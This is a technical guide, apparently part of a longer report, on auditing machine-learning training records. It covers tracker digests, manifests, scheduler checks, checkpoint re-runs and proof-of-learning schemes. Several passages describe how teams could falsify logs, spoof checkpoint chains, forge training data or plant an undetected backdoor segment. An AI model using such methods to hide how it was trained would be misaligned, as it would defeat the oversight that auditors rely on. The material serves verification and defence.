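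The `verify()` method in Weights & Biases skips references, so a successful result for an artifact that consists only of references provides no evidence about the data. When someone downloads a reference, Trackio compares the source's current checksum with the recorded one. But a mismatch produces only a warning and the download continues, so an automated job would train with the changed file. Trackio also skips any file already on the disk without checking its source again.

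### Dataset digests in MLflow

When a script logs a dataset with `log_input`, MLflow computes a digest from the data in memory. Unlike a file hash, this digest can be the same whether the rows came from a compressed or an uncompressed file. However, MLflow's digests are too short and often cover too little to support its claim that dataset tracking provides "complete lineage from raw data to model predictions."

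Earlier versions of MLflow computed an MD5 value and kept only its first 8 hexadecimal characters. MLflow's current source code still recommends a length of 8 and a maximum of 10, and the example in MLflow's dataset tutorial is `2a1e42c4`. Each character represents 4 bits, so 8 of them make 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. With k datasets, the probability that at least two share a digest by accident is about

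1 − e^(−k² / (2 × 2³²)).

The probability of an accidental collision reaches one half when k = √(2 × 2³² × ln 2), or about 77,000 datasets. For a team with 1,000 datasets, it is about 1 in 8,600. Databricks describes the digest as identifying a dataset only among those with the same name, and few names have more than a handful of versions, so accidental collisions are a minor problem.

MLflow's 32-bit digest is too short to stop a deliberate attack by a dishonest team or an intruder. A program that tries a million variants per second could find two datasets with the same digest in a fraction of a second, or match the digest of a given dataset in a little over an hour on average. Replacing MD5 with SHA-256 would not help unless MLflow also kept more of the result.

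MLflow converts a dataset loaded with Hugging Face's `datasets` library to tables of 10,000 rows each and computes the digest from the first table only, so an attacker can rewrite later rows without any search and the digest will stay the same. MLflow has had this limit since at least version 2.4.1. If the fine-tuning run's 2.1 billion tokens were stored in rows of 2,048 tokens, the dataset would have 1,024,000 rows, and the digest would cover less than 1 percent of them.

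An honest team can easily run into this limit too, because teams often extend a dataset by appending rows, and the longer version then has the same digest as the shorter one. MLflow separately records a profile with the dataset's row count and size, so a careful reader could notice the addition. The profile would not reveal an edit that left both figures unchanged.

Earlier versions applied the same limit to tables from the Python library pandas. A team can check whether its version does this by changing one value in row 10,001 of a table, logging the table again and comparing the two digests.

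For Spark data, MLflow hashes the query plan, the list of operations that produces the table, because this is much faster than hashing the records. The calculation ignores cosmetic differences such as column names, according to Apache Spark's *pyspark.sql.DataFrame.semanticHash*, which includes an example where two tables with differently named columns get the same value. The digest would also stay the same if someone replaced the files that the plan reads without changing the plan.

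If the Spark data is in a Delta table, a format that keeps numbered versions, the version number is a better identifier than the digest. MLflow's `load_delta` finds the version number first and then loads that version. `from_spark` takes a table that the script has already loaded and records the latest version unless the script specifies one. If someone updated the table after the script loaded it, the record may show a version that the run never read.

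For Polars, another library for tabular data, MLflow adds up the hashes of the individual rows. A comment in the source code describes this as "probably not the best way to hash." A sum is the same in any order, so shuffling the rows leaves the digest unchanged, although the order of the training data can affect the model's final weights.

MLflow computes a separate hash for evaluation datasets, and it covers the least. It includes only the number of rows, the column names, and the first and last five rows. (A description in the same source file gives 20 rows at each end, but the code uses five.) In a test set of 5,000 questions, a team could change the middle 4,990 questions or their answers without changing the hash. Even the other ten rows are hashed only as 64-bit values, which pandas computes with a fixed, published key.

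The other fields in the record don't make up for a weak digest. MLflow's *Interface Service.DatasetOrBuilder* warns that the recorded source may not reproduce the dataset exactly if the program modified the data before logging it. A script can record which revision of a Hugging Face dataset it loaded, but this is optional. Without the revision, the record gives only a name, and someone who loads that name later gets whatever its owner has published by then. A script can also supply its own digest, which MLflow accepts without checking it against the data.

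Signing the record does not fix these problems. *Training Provenance*, the guide to an MLflow plugin from ar.io, describes a signed dataset proof that contains the dataset's name, source and digest and a hash of its column structure, but not the rows. If the digest came from MLflow, the signature protects those 32 bits from later changes but does not identify the data any better. The plugin is stricter about the model because it hashes the model's files itself.

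### Names that move

An alias is a readable name, such as "latest" or "prod", that a tracker attaches to one version of an artifact and can later move to another. Aliases suit a program that should always load the newest model, but they don't reliably record which model it loaded. If the fine-tuning run's config lists its data as "training-data:latest", that name will refer to a different dataset as soon as someone logs a new version.

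The meaning of "latest" also varies. In Trackio, if a script logs files identical to an old version, the tracker reuses that version and leaves "latest" where it was. For example, if a team has reached v3 and a new run produces the same files as v1, "latest" still refers to v3 rather than the new run's output. In the Weights & Biases registry, a catalog shared across an organization, "latest" means the version that someone most recently linked there, which may be an old one.

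Version numbers are safer but are meaningful only within one collection. When someone links an artifact from a project to the registry, Weights & Biases gives it a version number from the registry's sequence, so the same files can be v3 in the project and v0 in the registry. A record should therefore include both the version number and the full name, including the team, project and collection.

Starting weights are often recorded without a version. In Hugging Face's example for Trackio, the metadata of a fine-tuned model gives its base model as "bert-base". A reader could tell roughly which model the team started from, but not which file.

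#### DVC and lakeFS

DVC (Data Version Control) is an open-source tool that extends Git to files too large to keep in a repository. It stores the data elsewhere and writes a small text file with the data's digest, which the engineer commits along with the code. The commit hash then identifies both the code and the data, so DVC works well with a tracker, which records that hash automatically. If the engineer defines the training steps as a DVC pipeline, `dvc.lock` also records the digest of each step's output.

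This works only if the data on disk matched the text file when the run started. DVC configures Git to ignore the data itself, so an engineer can edit the dataset and Git will still report a clean repository. Running `dvc status` before training shows whether the data has changed.

DVC uses MD5 by default, so a dishonest team could build two different datasets with the same digest. Until version 3.0, released in June 2023, DVC also converted Windows line endings in text files before hashing them. An auditor who runs an ordinary MD5 program on such a file may get a different digest from the one in an old DVC record, even though the file is intact.

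lakeFS, whose developer acquired DVC in November 2025, adds branches and commits to data in cloud storage. A program reads a file through an address that includes either a branch, such as `main`, or a commit identifier. The branch leads to whatever it currently contains, and the commit leads to the same snapshot every time, so the run should record the commit. For an outsider, however, a lakeFS commit is useful only with access to the team's lakeFS server. Someone who received the dataset on a disk would still need digests of the files.

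### Recording a manifest

A team can avoid most of these problems, whichever tracker it uses, by making its own manifest with SHA-256. On Linux, three commands do this for a dataset in the folder `/data/train`:

```
cd /data/train
find -L . -type f -print0 | LC_ALL=C sort -z | xargs -0 sha256sum > ../train.sha256
sha256sum ../train.sha256
```

The second command lists every file in the folder and its subfolders, sorts the list, and writes one line per file with its digest and path. The `-L` option includes files that the folder only links to, which are common on shared clusters. Without sorting, two people with identical files would produce manifests in different orders, and the manifests' digests would differ. The manifest goes outside the folder so that it doesn't list itself. The last command prints the digest of the manifest.

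Those 64 characters identify the whole dataset. If someone changes, adds, removes or renames a file, the manifest changes, and so does its digest.

The script should upload the manifest as an artifact of the run and log the manifest's digest as a parameter in MLflow or a config value in Weights & Biases. MLflow's own dataset digest field is unsuitable because its recommended maximum length is 10 characters. The team should follow the same steps for the starting weights before training and for the checkpoint after the script finishes writing it. A manifest also works for large checkpoints, which often consist of several files.

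It is best to run the commands inside the training job, on the folder the script is about to open. A manifest copied from the dataset's publisher lists the files as released, which may differ from those on the training machine if the download was incomplete or someone corrected the data. If the script reads its data directly from cloud storage without keeping a complete local copy, it can hash each file as it arrives and write the manifest at the end.

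To check the data later, the auditor first computes the digest of the manifest and compares it with the one on the run's page. The auditor then runs the same commands on the files received and compares the new manifest with the old one. The command `sha256sum --check` shows which files have changed, but it ignores any files in the folder that the manifest doesn't list.

Hashing the 14-gigabyte checkpoint takes only 14 seconds at one gigabyte per second. A 100-terabyte dataset would take about 28 hours at that speed, but many processors can hash separate files in parallel if the storage is fast enough. The team also has to keep the exact files, because saving the same rows again with different compression would change the files' digests.

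An intruder who can edit the run's record could replace the logged digest too, so the team should also sign the manifest or give its digest to someone outside the team when the run begins.

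## Finding missing and false entries

An auditor can use a digest to confirm that they have the dataset listed in a run's record, but not that the record lists every dataset or that the run used the settings shown on the same page. Errors like these usually leave traces elsewhere, such as in the metrics, the log of the scheduler that assigned the machines, or the weights. Most of the checks that find them take far less compute than the training did.

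### How honest records go wrong

An auditor can sometimes tell that an engineer ran a script with uncommitted changes because the run's page doesn't match the commit. The config may contain a setting that the committed script never reads, or the run may have logged a metric that the committed script never computes. Neither sign appears if the engineer changed only a number inside the code.

Overridden settings, like the batch size in the earlier example, can also leave traces. The learning rate is the easiest to check, because many scripts log it once in the config and again as a metric at every step. If the config lists 0.0003 and the metric peaks at 0.0001, the metric is probably right, since scripts usually read it from the optimizer. An auditor can check the batch size by dividing the tokens processed by the number of steps, if the script logged both, or by working backward from how long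 the job took.

Restarts complicate the record. Suppose the fine-tuning job crashes at step 1,900 and restarts from a checkpoint saved at step 1,800. If the new process opens a new run, its page begins at step 1,801 with an already low loss (the model's error), and neither run's page covers the whole job. If the process continues the old run, it logs steps 1,801 to 1,900 a second time. MLflow keeps both values for each step, with different times. Weights & Biases ignores a value whose step number is lower than the latest one, so its page keeps the abandoned attempt's losses for those steps, although the final weights contain none of that attempt's updates. In both trackers, the timestamps show a gap.

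According to the Kempner Institute, Weights & Biases users can also restart a run on purpose, either by rewinding it to correct its history from a chosen step or by forking it into a new run to try a variation. An auditor who receives a forked run also needs the parent run's config, because the steps before the fork used the parent's settings.

When training uses several GPUs, each usually has its own process, which handles part of every batch. Scripts often let only the first process log, to avoid duplicate entries. If the engineer forgets to combine the processes' results first, the logged loss in a run on eight GPUs covers only an eighth of the batch, and the logged batch size may be 65,536 tokens instead of 524,288. A figure that is off by a factor of exactly the number of GPUs is a good sign of this mistake. On a cluster with many machines, the hardware charts may also cover only the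 first one, so the record would not show a faulty GPU on another machine.

Many clusters don't give their training machines internet access. Weights & Biases can then save the run to a local folder until someone uploads it with `wandb sync`. If the cluster clears its temporary storage first, the run never appears in the tracker. Someone may also delete failed runs to tidy up a project. In both cases, the scheduler's log lists a job that has no matching run. Deletions matter most when a team reports its best result, since the best of three attempts is stronger evidence for a method than the best of 40.

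Engineers often clean and filter data before the run starts, using commands that no tracker records. Padovani, Anantharaj and Fiore (2025), in *Provenance Tracking in Large-Scale Machine Learning Systems*, observe that people often lose these improvised transformations and the software setup commands, and then get slightly different results when they try to repeat the work. Their library, yProv4ML, is meant to save console commands with their output. An auditor should suspect missing preprocessing when no recorded run produced a dataset, or when the dataset's size doesn't match the public source it supposedly came from.

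### Deliberate misreporting

A dishonest team can produce any of these errors on purpose. The tracker's server stores whatever numbers the training process sends and cannot independently check what the GPUs did. A team could leave out a dataset, understate the number of steps, or write a short loop that sends 4,000 invented losses without training anything.

Invented training curves can be hard to detect. *SciCheck* tested this with small networks of 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. The forger trained for part of the run, then filled in the rest by copying statistics from the last genuine pass through the data and adding a little noise. Each record contained at least 15 statistics per step, including the loss and the size of the updates. The paper gave three automatic detectors pairs of runs, one forged and one honest, each chosen at random. No detector rated the forged run as more suspicious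 in over 56 percent of pairs, when guessing would give 50 percent. However, one of the detectors identified runs trained on corrupted labels or images almost every time on two of the three types of network.

The corrupted runs were easier to catch because their statistics accurately recorded abnormal training. *SciCheck* also tested an attack that reverses the sign of some entries in each update. Reversing a share *s* of the entries reduces one statistic, which measures how far they agree in direction, to about (1 − 2*s*)² of its normal value. Reversing 10 percent of them therefore reduces it to about 64 percent of normal, and reversing 30 percent reduces it to about 16 percent. Such statistics help an honest team find sabotage or bugs, but a team that lies about its training can submit statistics from a different, honest run.

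#### A dispute settled with training logs

In January 2026 the South Korean company Upstage used its training records to answer a public accusation that its model Solar Open 100B was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. Upstage had entered Solar Open 100B in a government program that required entrants to train their models from scratch. Ko Suk-hyun, the head of another AI company, made the accusation on January 1. According to KoreaTechDesk, his evidence was a 96.8 percent similarity between the two models' LayerNorm parameters, a small group of weights that help keep values in a stable range.

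The next day, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs, checkpoints and loss curves to about 70 people from industry and government, with a livestream on YouTube. He called the record a "parenting diary." According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, Ko apologized on January 3 and said he had published his claim before cross-checking it.

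The loss curve was relevant evidence because a model that continued from someone else's weights would normally start with a much lower loss than an untrained one. An untrained language model spreads its guesses almost evenly over its vocabulary, so its loss starts near the natural logarithm of the vocabulary's size. Digital Today gives Solar Open's vocabulary as 196,000 entries, so training from scratch would start at a loss of about 12.2. But copying only the inner layers and attaching a new vocabulary would also produce a high starting loss, followed by an unusually fast fall. The checkpoints were better evidence because a team can invent a curve, but an outsider can measure the loss of each checkpoint and compare it with the log.

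The figure of 0.0004 percent was less useful. KoreaTechDesk reported it as the share of Solar Open's parameters that matched the Chinese model's, while Digital Today reported it as the share of the model made up of the disputed LayerNorm parameters. Ko's evidence looks narrow by the second account, but that doesn't establish that the other 99.9996 percent is original.

The program's organizers also had ten external specialists review the teams' technical reports and training logs, according to The Korea Times' *Naver Cloud, NC AI cut from national AI foundation model race* (2026). Upstage was not among the teams cut.

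### How complete records are in practice

Researchers have published little direct evidence on finding missing and false entries. *Studying Logging Practice in Machine Learning-based Applications* (2023) examined logging statements in machine-learning code and found that a high proportion used general-purpose libraries, which mostly write lines of text. It suggested that many practitioners might not know about MLflow or Weights & Biases. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025), only 15 logging statements, or 4.4 percent, recorded model weights. That study's survey of practitioners received just 12 responses, too few to estimate how common any practice is.

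Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues wrote in *Empirical Characterization of Logging Smells in Machine Learning Code* (January 2026) that nobody had yet systematically studied bad logging habits in machine-learning code. They proposed to do so by searching open-source projects on GitHub, which would leave out companies' private code.

In *Verifying Machine Learning Interpretability Requirements through Provenance* (April 2026), Vonderhaar, Couder and colleagues argued that five common tools, including MLflow, Weights & Biases and DVC, can track versions and hyperparameters but are not built to record preprocessing steps or the choice of features (the columns of data a model uses). They say a full record must also include the rules for including or excluding data, who labeled the data and when, and who made each change.

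They based this view on the tools' design and did not count gaps in real runs. An engineer can always log a preprocessing script as an artifact. To show the value of a fuller record, they logged a simple linear regression with yProv4ML, then repeated it in Microsoft Excel from the record alone. They removed the empty rows, standardized the input, fitted the line and got the same result. Such a regression has one correct answer, so it is much easier to repeat than the training of a neural network.

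Authors sometimes find gaps in their own records. *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?* (2026) includes an audit of its archived experiments. The archive lacked exact learning rates, batch sizes and stopping rules for some groups of runs. It held the average results for the central table but not the results for each seed, so the authors could not calculate how much the scores varied and did not claim statistical significance. They had also translated text with GPT-4 but recorded only the model family, not the exact version. They reported these gaps instead of filling them from memory, which is good practice.

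#### Attempts to repeat experiments

Several larger studies tried to repeat experiments from published code rather than tracker records. Their success rates don't apply directly to tracker records, but they show which missing details make experiments hard to repeat.

*Automated Modernization of Machine Learning Engineering Notebooks for Reproducibility* (2026) reran 12,106 notebooks from the competition site Kaggle in a current software environment. It counted a notebook as reproducible if a statistical test found no difference between the old and new scores, or if the new scores didn't vary and were within 10 percent of the old one. Only 3,171 notebooks, or 26 percent, passed. Most of the others stopped with an error and produced no result file. A saved list of package versions would probably have prevented some of these failures. But 580 notebooks finished without an error, produced a file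 and still got a different score, so an auditor can't treat an error-free run as confirmation of the original result.

*A Dataset For Computational Reproducibility* (2025) collected 38 computational experiments and ran 18 of them (47 percent) with at least one tool made for the purpose. The main obstacles were missing data or files (16 percent) and incompatible software versions (10 percent).

In *RECLAIM* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce specific numbers from machine-learning papers. The agents had run the paper's own entrypoint, the script that starts the experiment, in 58 of 73 successful attempts (79%) and 160 of 299 failed ones (54%). Papers with a working entrypoint may also be better documented in other ways, but saving the exact command that launched a run takes almost no effort. According to *ReproBridge* (2026), people also often have to reconstruct how a run's raw outputs became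 the score in the paper. A tracker that records only the final score doesn't preserve that step.

### Public training logs

A few organizations publish enough for outsiders to compare a log with the model it describes. Ai2, a nonprofit institute, has released logs, data and intermediate checkpoints for its OLMo models, and Stanford's Marin project runs its training experiments in public. *K2-V2* (2025) describes another language model released with its full training history and training data. With such a release, a reader can load an intermediate checkpoint, measure its loss on the published data and compare the result with the value in the log.

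A release can contain less than its announcement describes. On September 3, 2026, MBZUAI (2026), a university in Abu Dhabi, announced K2 Horizon, a family of six models with up to 375 billion parameters, and described every model as fully open, "with weights, code, training data, and methodology." But MBZUAI's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, a page for a version of the largest model, says the university has released the final checkpoint and that the intermediate checkpoints, data and training code "will be released." Until then, outsiders can test the finished model but can't check how it was trained.

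### Rebuilding the code

The cheapest check on the fine-tuning run needs only the repository, the commit hash and any saved patch:

```
git checkout COMMIT
git apply --check diff.patch
git apply diff.patch
```

The second command reports an error if the patch doesn't fit the commit, which suggests that one of them belongs to a different run. The auditor should then confirm that the script reads every setting in the config and computes every metric on the page. A commit dated after the run began is suspicious, but an earlier date proves little, because Git takes the date from the engineer's computer and lets the engineer change it.

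If the auditor also has the starting weights, the data and the seed, rerunning the first few training steps is a good test. The script normally computes the first loss before it changes any weights, so small differences between the two runs haven't had time to build up. With the same first batch, the new value should match the logged one to several digits. A clear mismatch means the code, data, starting weights or seed differ from the original. Ten steps would take a little over a minute on the original eight GPUs.

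### Comparing the record with the scheduler's log

Training a language model takes a predictable amount of arithmetic. For each token, the model multiplies by each weight and adds the result, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. A model with *N* weights trained on *D* tokens therefore needs about

*C* = 6*ND* operations.

For the fine-tuning run, *N* is 7 billion and *D* is 4,000 × 524,288, or 2.097 billion, so

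*C* = 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2.097 × 10⁹) ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁹.

An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion operations per second (989 teraflops) in the 16-bit arithmetic that training commonly uses. Much of that capacity goes unused while the GPU waits for data or for other GPUs, and 40 percent of the peak is a reasonable rate for a well-tuned job. At that rate, the run needs about 62 GPU-hours. Eight GPUs would finish in 7.7 hours, at 7 seconds per step.

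The formula leaves out some operations, including part of the attention mechanism, which relates tokens to each other. These operations add a few percent to the computation when the model processes 2,048 tokens at a time, and more for longer passages. The formula also needs adjusting if the team trained only a small set of added weights, because training then skips some of the computation.

The auditor can compare the estimate with the cluster's scheduler. On Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, this command lists when a job started and ended and which machines it had:

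```
sacct -j JOBID --format=JobID,Start,End,Elapsed,AllocTRES,State
```

Suppose the team wants to hide three quarters of the training, perhaps because it used data it had no right to, and stops logging after step 1,000. The two records might look like this:

| | Tracker's page | Scheduler's log |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 8 H100s | 8 H100s |
| Start | 09:05 | 09:00 |
| End | 11:01 | 16:54 |
| Training steps | 1,000 | Not recorded |
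| GPU-hours | 15.5 | 63.2 |

The tracker's page is internally consistent, because 1,000 steps at 40 percent of the GPUs' capacity should take just under two hours. But the job kept its GPUs for almost six hours more. If the team instead stretched the logged times to cover those extra hours, each step would appear to take 28 seconds instead of 7, and the GPUs would appear to have run at under 10 percent of capacity.

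Neither pattern proves dishonesty. Slow storage can leave GPUs idle, and a job may spend hours on evaluation or hang after training ends. The auditor should ask what happened during the unexplained time and check the GPU usage charts, if the tracker or the cluster kept them. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows* (2026) recommends automatically recording the machine type and accelerator usage, which would make this question easier to answer.

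The check is firmer when a job finishes too quickly. Even at full capacity, the eight GPUs would need 3.1 hours for 4,000 steps, so a job that lasted two hours cannot have done all of that training in 16-bit arithmetic. The batch-size error described earlier, where an override halved the real number of tokens, would also stand out. The job would finish in 3.9 hours, and if the recorded batch size were correct, the GPUs would have worked at 80 percent of capacity, far above what training normally achieves.

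Storage logs give a second set of times. If the script saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, new files should appear about 58 minutes apart. Timestamps from a cloud storage service are better evidence than those on an ordinary disk, where any user can change a file's timestamp with one command. A team could still hide training by doing it on a cluster it doesn't mention, or by altering the scheduler's log if it runs the cluster itself.

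### Testing a checkpoint against its logged loss

The auditor can next load a saved checkpoint, measure its loss and compare the result with the log. Measuring the loss takes about 2*N* operations per token because it requires only a forward pass. A single H100 at 40 percent of capacity would need about 35 seconds to process a validation set (held-out data for measuring progress) of one million tokens.

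The comparison has to use the same text, tokenizer and averaging method as the original script. Validation loss is better than training loss here, because the training script may have logged a smoothed value or one from a single GPU. The loss logged at a given step may also have been computed with the weights from just before or just after that step's update. Once these details are accounted for, the values should agree closely. If the checkpoint labeled "step 2,000" has the loss that the log gives for step 3,500, someone has probably mislabeled the file or combined two runs.

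This check tests whether the log matches the weights. A forger who invents a smooth curve would also need checkpoints that match it, and the simplest way to get them is to train a model. But two models trained on different data can have the same validation loss, so the check reveals little about which data the team used.

### Repeating a segment

To test the data and settings as well, the auditor can load one checkpoint, repeat the training up to the next checkpoint and compare the weights. Small numerical differences have much less time to grow over 50 steps than over 4,000. Cesarano and Monperrus describe the general idea as checking for statistical consistency instead of identical bits, but note that this does not yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs.

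*SciCheck* measures the difference with a ratio. If *w* is the starting checkpoint, *w*′ the team's next checkpoint and *ŵ* the result of repeating the steps, the error is

*e* = ‖*ŵ* − *w*′‖ / ‖*ŵ* − *w*‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between two sets of weights. The ratio is 0 if the repeat lands exactly on the team's checkpoint. It is 1 if the team did no training and saved the same weights twice. To set the tolerance, the verifier repeats segments of an honest run of its own and allows ten times the largest error it sees.

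The auditor doesn't need to repeat everything. If a share *s* of the segments is fabricated and the auditor picks *k* segments at random, the chance of including at least one fabricated segment is at least

1 − (1 − *s*)^*k*.

Checking ten segments should, in theory, miss a run that is 30 percent fabricated at most 3 percent of the time, and *SciCheck* measured a miss rate of 2 to 4 percent. For a run that is 10 percent fabricated, the theoretical limit is 35 percent, and the measured rate was 31 to 49 percent. Checking 29 segments would give a 95 percent chance of catching such a run.

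Rerunning a 50-step segment of the fine-tuning run would take about six minutes on eight GPUs. Ten segments would use 7.7 GPU-hours, an eighth of the original training. Storage is the larger obstacle. Resuming training requires more than the 14-gigabyte checkpoint, because common optimizers also keep two running averages for every weight. At four bytes per value, a complete checkpoint takes 84 gigabytes, and saving one every 50 steps would take 6.7 terabytes. Most teams save far less often. To reduce storage, *SciCheck* has the team publish a digest of each pass's checkpoints, then learn which segments the verifier has drawn and delete the checkpoints for the rest.

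That order of events lets the team fabricate the rest of the run safely, because once it has seen all ten draws, it knows that nobody will check anything else. The guarantee holds only if the draws stay secret until the team has committed to the whole run. The verifier must also check that each segment ends where the next begins and that the last ends at the released model. Otherwise a team could submit genuine segments from one run and the model from another.

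The tolerance can also be a weakness. On the image-classification network, numerical variation between repeats was so large that the tolerance reached 0.84 in some cases. One segment with 35 genuine steps and 15 missing ones passed with an error of 0.58. Random checks can also easily miss a single altered segment, such as one that plants a backdoor. If the auditor drew ten of the fine-tuning run's 80 segments, they would miss it seven times out of eight.

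### Proof-of-learning and its successors

*SciCheck* builds on an idea from *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), which mainly addressed stolen models. If two companies claim the same weights, the one that trained them should be able to show the intermediate checkpoints and the data used to get from one checkpoint to the next. A verifier repeats some of the training steps. The 2021 paper's goals included making verification require less computation than training and keeping the extra work during training small.

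*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition for a valid log. If θᵢ is a checkpoint, xᵢ the data that follows it and *g* the training update, every entry must satisfy

*d*(θᵢ₊₁, *g*(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε,

where *d* is a distance and ε is the tolerance. The verifier has to choose the tolerance carefully. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) explains that it should be larger than the error from honestly repeating a step but far smaller than the distance between two separate trainings of the same model.

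A thief can exploit this condition. The thief writes a long series of checkpoints that starts from random weights and moves toward the stolen model in steps shorter than ε, and lists a learning rate close to zero. Each repeated update then barely moves the weights, so it lands within the tolerance of the next checkpoint even though no training took place. *SciCheck*'s ratio makes this trick harder because it divides the error by the distance that the repeated segment moved. However, *SciCheck* was not tested against forgers who design their logs to pass when training is repeated.

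According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), papers from 2022 and 2023 showed that attackers could produce false proofs with little compute, and a full fix may require a better understanding of how training works.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* describes another attack, called forging, which replaces some training examples in the log with others that produce almost the same updates. The altered log still passes, so a team that trained on a forbidden document might be able to leave it out of the log. Repeating a segment therefore shows only that the listed data could have produced the checkpoint, not that it did. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) raised the same concern about whole runs, that a developer might construct a second, "spoof" history that ends in exactly the same weights.

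*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shifted the goal from proving ownership of a model to proving which data went into it, which the paper calls proof-of-training-data. It proposes two defenses. In the first, the trainer commits to a random seed before training, which leaves less freedom to search for convenient data or starting weights afterward. The second relies on a model temporarily doing better on examples it has just seen. If a log lists a document between two checkpoints, the later checkpoint should do better on that document. In the paper's experiments, the procedures caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature.

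The second defense is better at confirming listed data than at finding unlisted data. *Training Witnesses* points out that a model can show the expected improvement on every listed document and still have trained on others. In the paper's tests, the 2023 method did not reliably detect added data.

*PoLO* (2025) avoids repeating training steps. It divides training into stages and embeds a watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights, at each one. Each watermark's key depends on the previous stage and on a secret number from the verifier, so a thief can't easily reconstruct the chain. According to the paper's analysis, forged data can't be used to fake the proof because the proof is separate from the dataset, but the paper did not test this experimentally. That separation also makes the method more useful for showing who trained a model than what they trained it on.

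Zero-knowledge proofs offer a stronger guarantee. They let someone prove that a computation followed stated rules without revealing its private inputs. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) applies them to a method that trains only a small set of added weights. A verifier could check the proof in under 0.2 seconds, but producing it took 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per training step of 2,048 tokens. At that rate, proving 4,000 steps would take 19 to 35 hours. The fine-tuning run processes 256 times as many tokens per step and changes every weight, so the method is far too slow for it.

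*Training Witnesses* takes a fingerprint at every update and also repeats some of the updates. In the main tests, repeating a random 1 percent of updates during the training itself was enough to detect swapped, added and removed data almost every time, at the amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. The researchers also tried to change a model's behavior without changing its fingerprint, but could not do so without badly damaging the model. To make the system fast enough for practical use, they rely on a deliberately obscured program that signs the record. This program runs on the trainer's own machines, but they assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate it.

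## How records are changed, deleted or lost

Trackers let people edit finished runs, so a record that was accurate when logged can be false by the time an auditor reads it. Most edits are routine, such as fixing a misleading name or adding a note. But the same functions let someone change a recorded setting or delete a run, and the tool often does not keep the old value.

### Edits to MLflow runs

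MLflow has different rules for overwriting metrics, tags and parameters. According to Databricks' *Log Batch*, the server never overwrites a metric, so logging one again adds another value to the series, but a new value for a tag replaces the old one. Databricks Labs says that nobody can change a parameter's value once a script has written it, and that trying to do so causes an error.

All of this applies whether or not the run has ended. In the Stack Overflow thread *How to add more metrics to a finished mlflow run*, a user reopens an old run by its identifier and adds a new parameter. Because MLflow doesn't store when a parameter was logged, someone could add a weight-decay value to the fine-tuning run months later and it would look like the parameters logged on the first day. According to the thread, some older versions, up to 1.19, also let users overwrite existing parameters, so the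 rule against overwriting offers less assurance for runs from that period.

MLflow keeps a metric's old values, but a team can still change the value shown in the list of runs. The list displays one value per metric, normally the one with the highest step number. If the team adds a better accuracy at a higher step, the list will show it, and the original will remain only in the full series. The team can also backdate the addition, because the script that logs a value supplies its timestamp.

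The commit hash is a tag, so it falls under the weakest rule: anyone who can edit the run can replace it with the hash of a tidier commit, and the database will keep only the new one. A training script can guard against this by also logging the hash as a parameter at the start of the run.

According to Databricks' *Update*, a user can also change a run's name, status and end time. A user can therefore mark a failed run as finished, and a team that hid part of its training could change the end time to match its account. The scheduler's log is therefore better evidence of when a job ended.

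MLflow keeps artifact files in separate storage and records no digest for an ordinary file. If someone logs a new checkpoint under the old path, it replaces the original, and the run's page still lists a file with the same name. The manifest digest recommended earlier would reveal the swap, and it is logged as a parameter, which is the hardest field to change.

### Edits to Weights & Biases runs

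Weights & Biases has no equivalent of MLflow's locked parameters. Weights & Biases' *How do I update run config, tags and notes via the wandb API* explains how to edit a finished run's config, name, tags and notes without repeating the experiment. Changing the recorded learning rate takes three lines:

```
run = wandb.Api().run("team/project/run_id")
run.config["learning_rate"] = 0.0001
run.update()
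```

The same interface can change the summary, which holds the headline value of each metric. Weights & Biases' *Run* lists several ways to read a metric's full history but none to edit a single point in it, so an auditor can compare the summary with the history. A difference may not be a sign of tampering, because some scripts deliberately keep the best value in the summary instead of the last.

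A user can also declare an artifact as an input or output of a run that has already ended. For example, a user could add a clean dataset as an input to the fine-tuning run long after it trained on another one. If the script logged the original dataset, that link would probably remain beside the new one, because the reference lists no method for removing an input.

Artifacts are more reliable than configs because their manifests stay fixed once logged. However, according to Weights & Biases' *Update an artifact*, users can change an artifact's description, metadata and aliases. If a team recorded a dataset's license or a model's parent in the metadata, the digests in the manifest do not protect that information.

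### Edits to ML Metadata

ML Metadata lets a program change artifacts and executions after recording them, but not the events that link them. A program that writes an artifact or execution without an identifier creates a new record, while one that supplies an existing identifier updates the old record. If someone changes the path stored for artifact 12, the tokenized dataset in the earlier example, its events will still point to artifact 12, but anyone who follows them will find different data.

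According to release notes reproduced by PyUp, the store keeps creation and last-update times for artifacts, executions and contexts. But an update replaces the old value. A late update time is only a reason to investigate, because programs normally update an execution at least once, to mark it as complete.

Google also offers a hosted store, Vertex ML Metadata. According to Google Cloud, a single request can update chosen fields of an execution, or create the execution if it does not exist. According to a copy of Google's interface reference in the Chromium repository, a program can send an ETag (here, a label for the record's current version) to avoid overwriting someone else's change. Without one, the update overwrites whatever is there. ETags prevent accidental overwrites between two programs, but someone who wants to falsify the record can read the current ETag and send it.

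### Deletion and expiry

Deleting a run in MLflow is reversible at first. According to the blogger Claudia, MLflow changes a field in the database from "active" to "deleted" and leaves the rest of the run in place. Unlike runs, registered models are removed immediately. Databricks keeps deleted runs for 30 days on its hosted service, where users can see them by choosing "Deleted" in the State filter.

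On a team's own server, deleted runs stay in the database until someone purges them. The Stack Overflow thread *How do you permanently delete an experiment in mlflow* recommends the command `mlflow gc`, available since version 1.11.0, which permanently removes runs marked as deleted, along with their artifacts. An auditor who wants to know how many attempts preceded the reported result should ask for both active and deleted runs, and for the date of the last purge.

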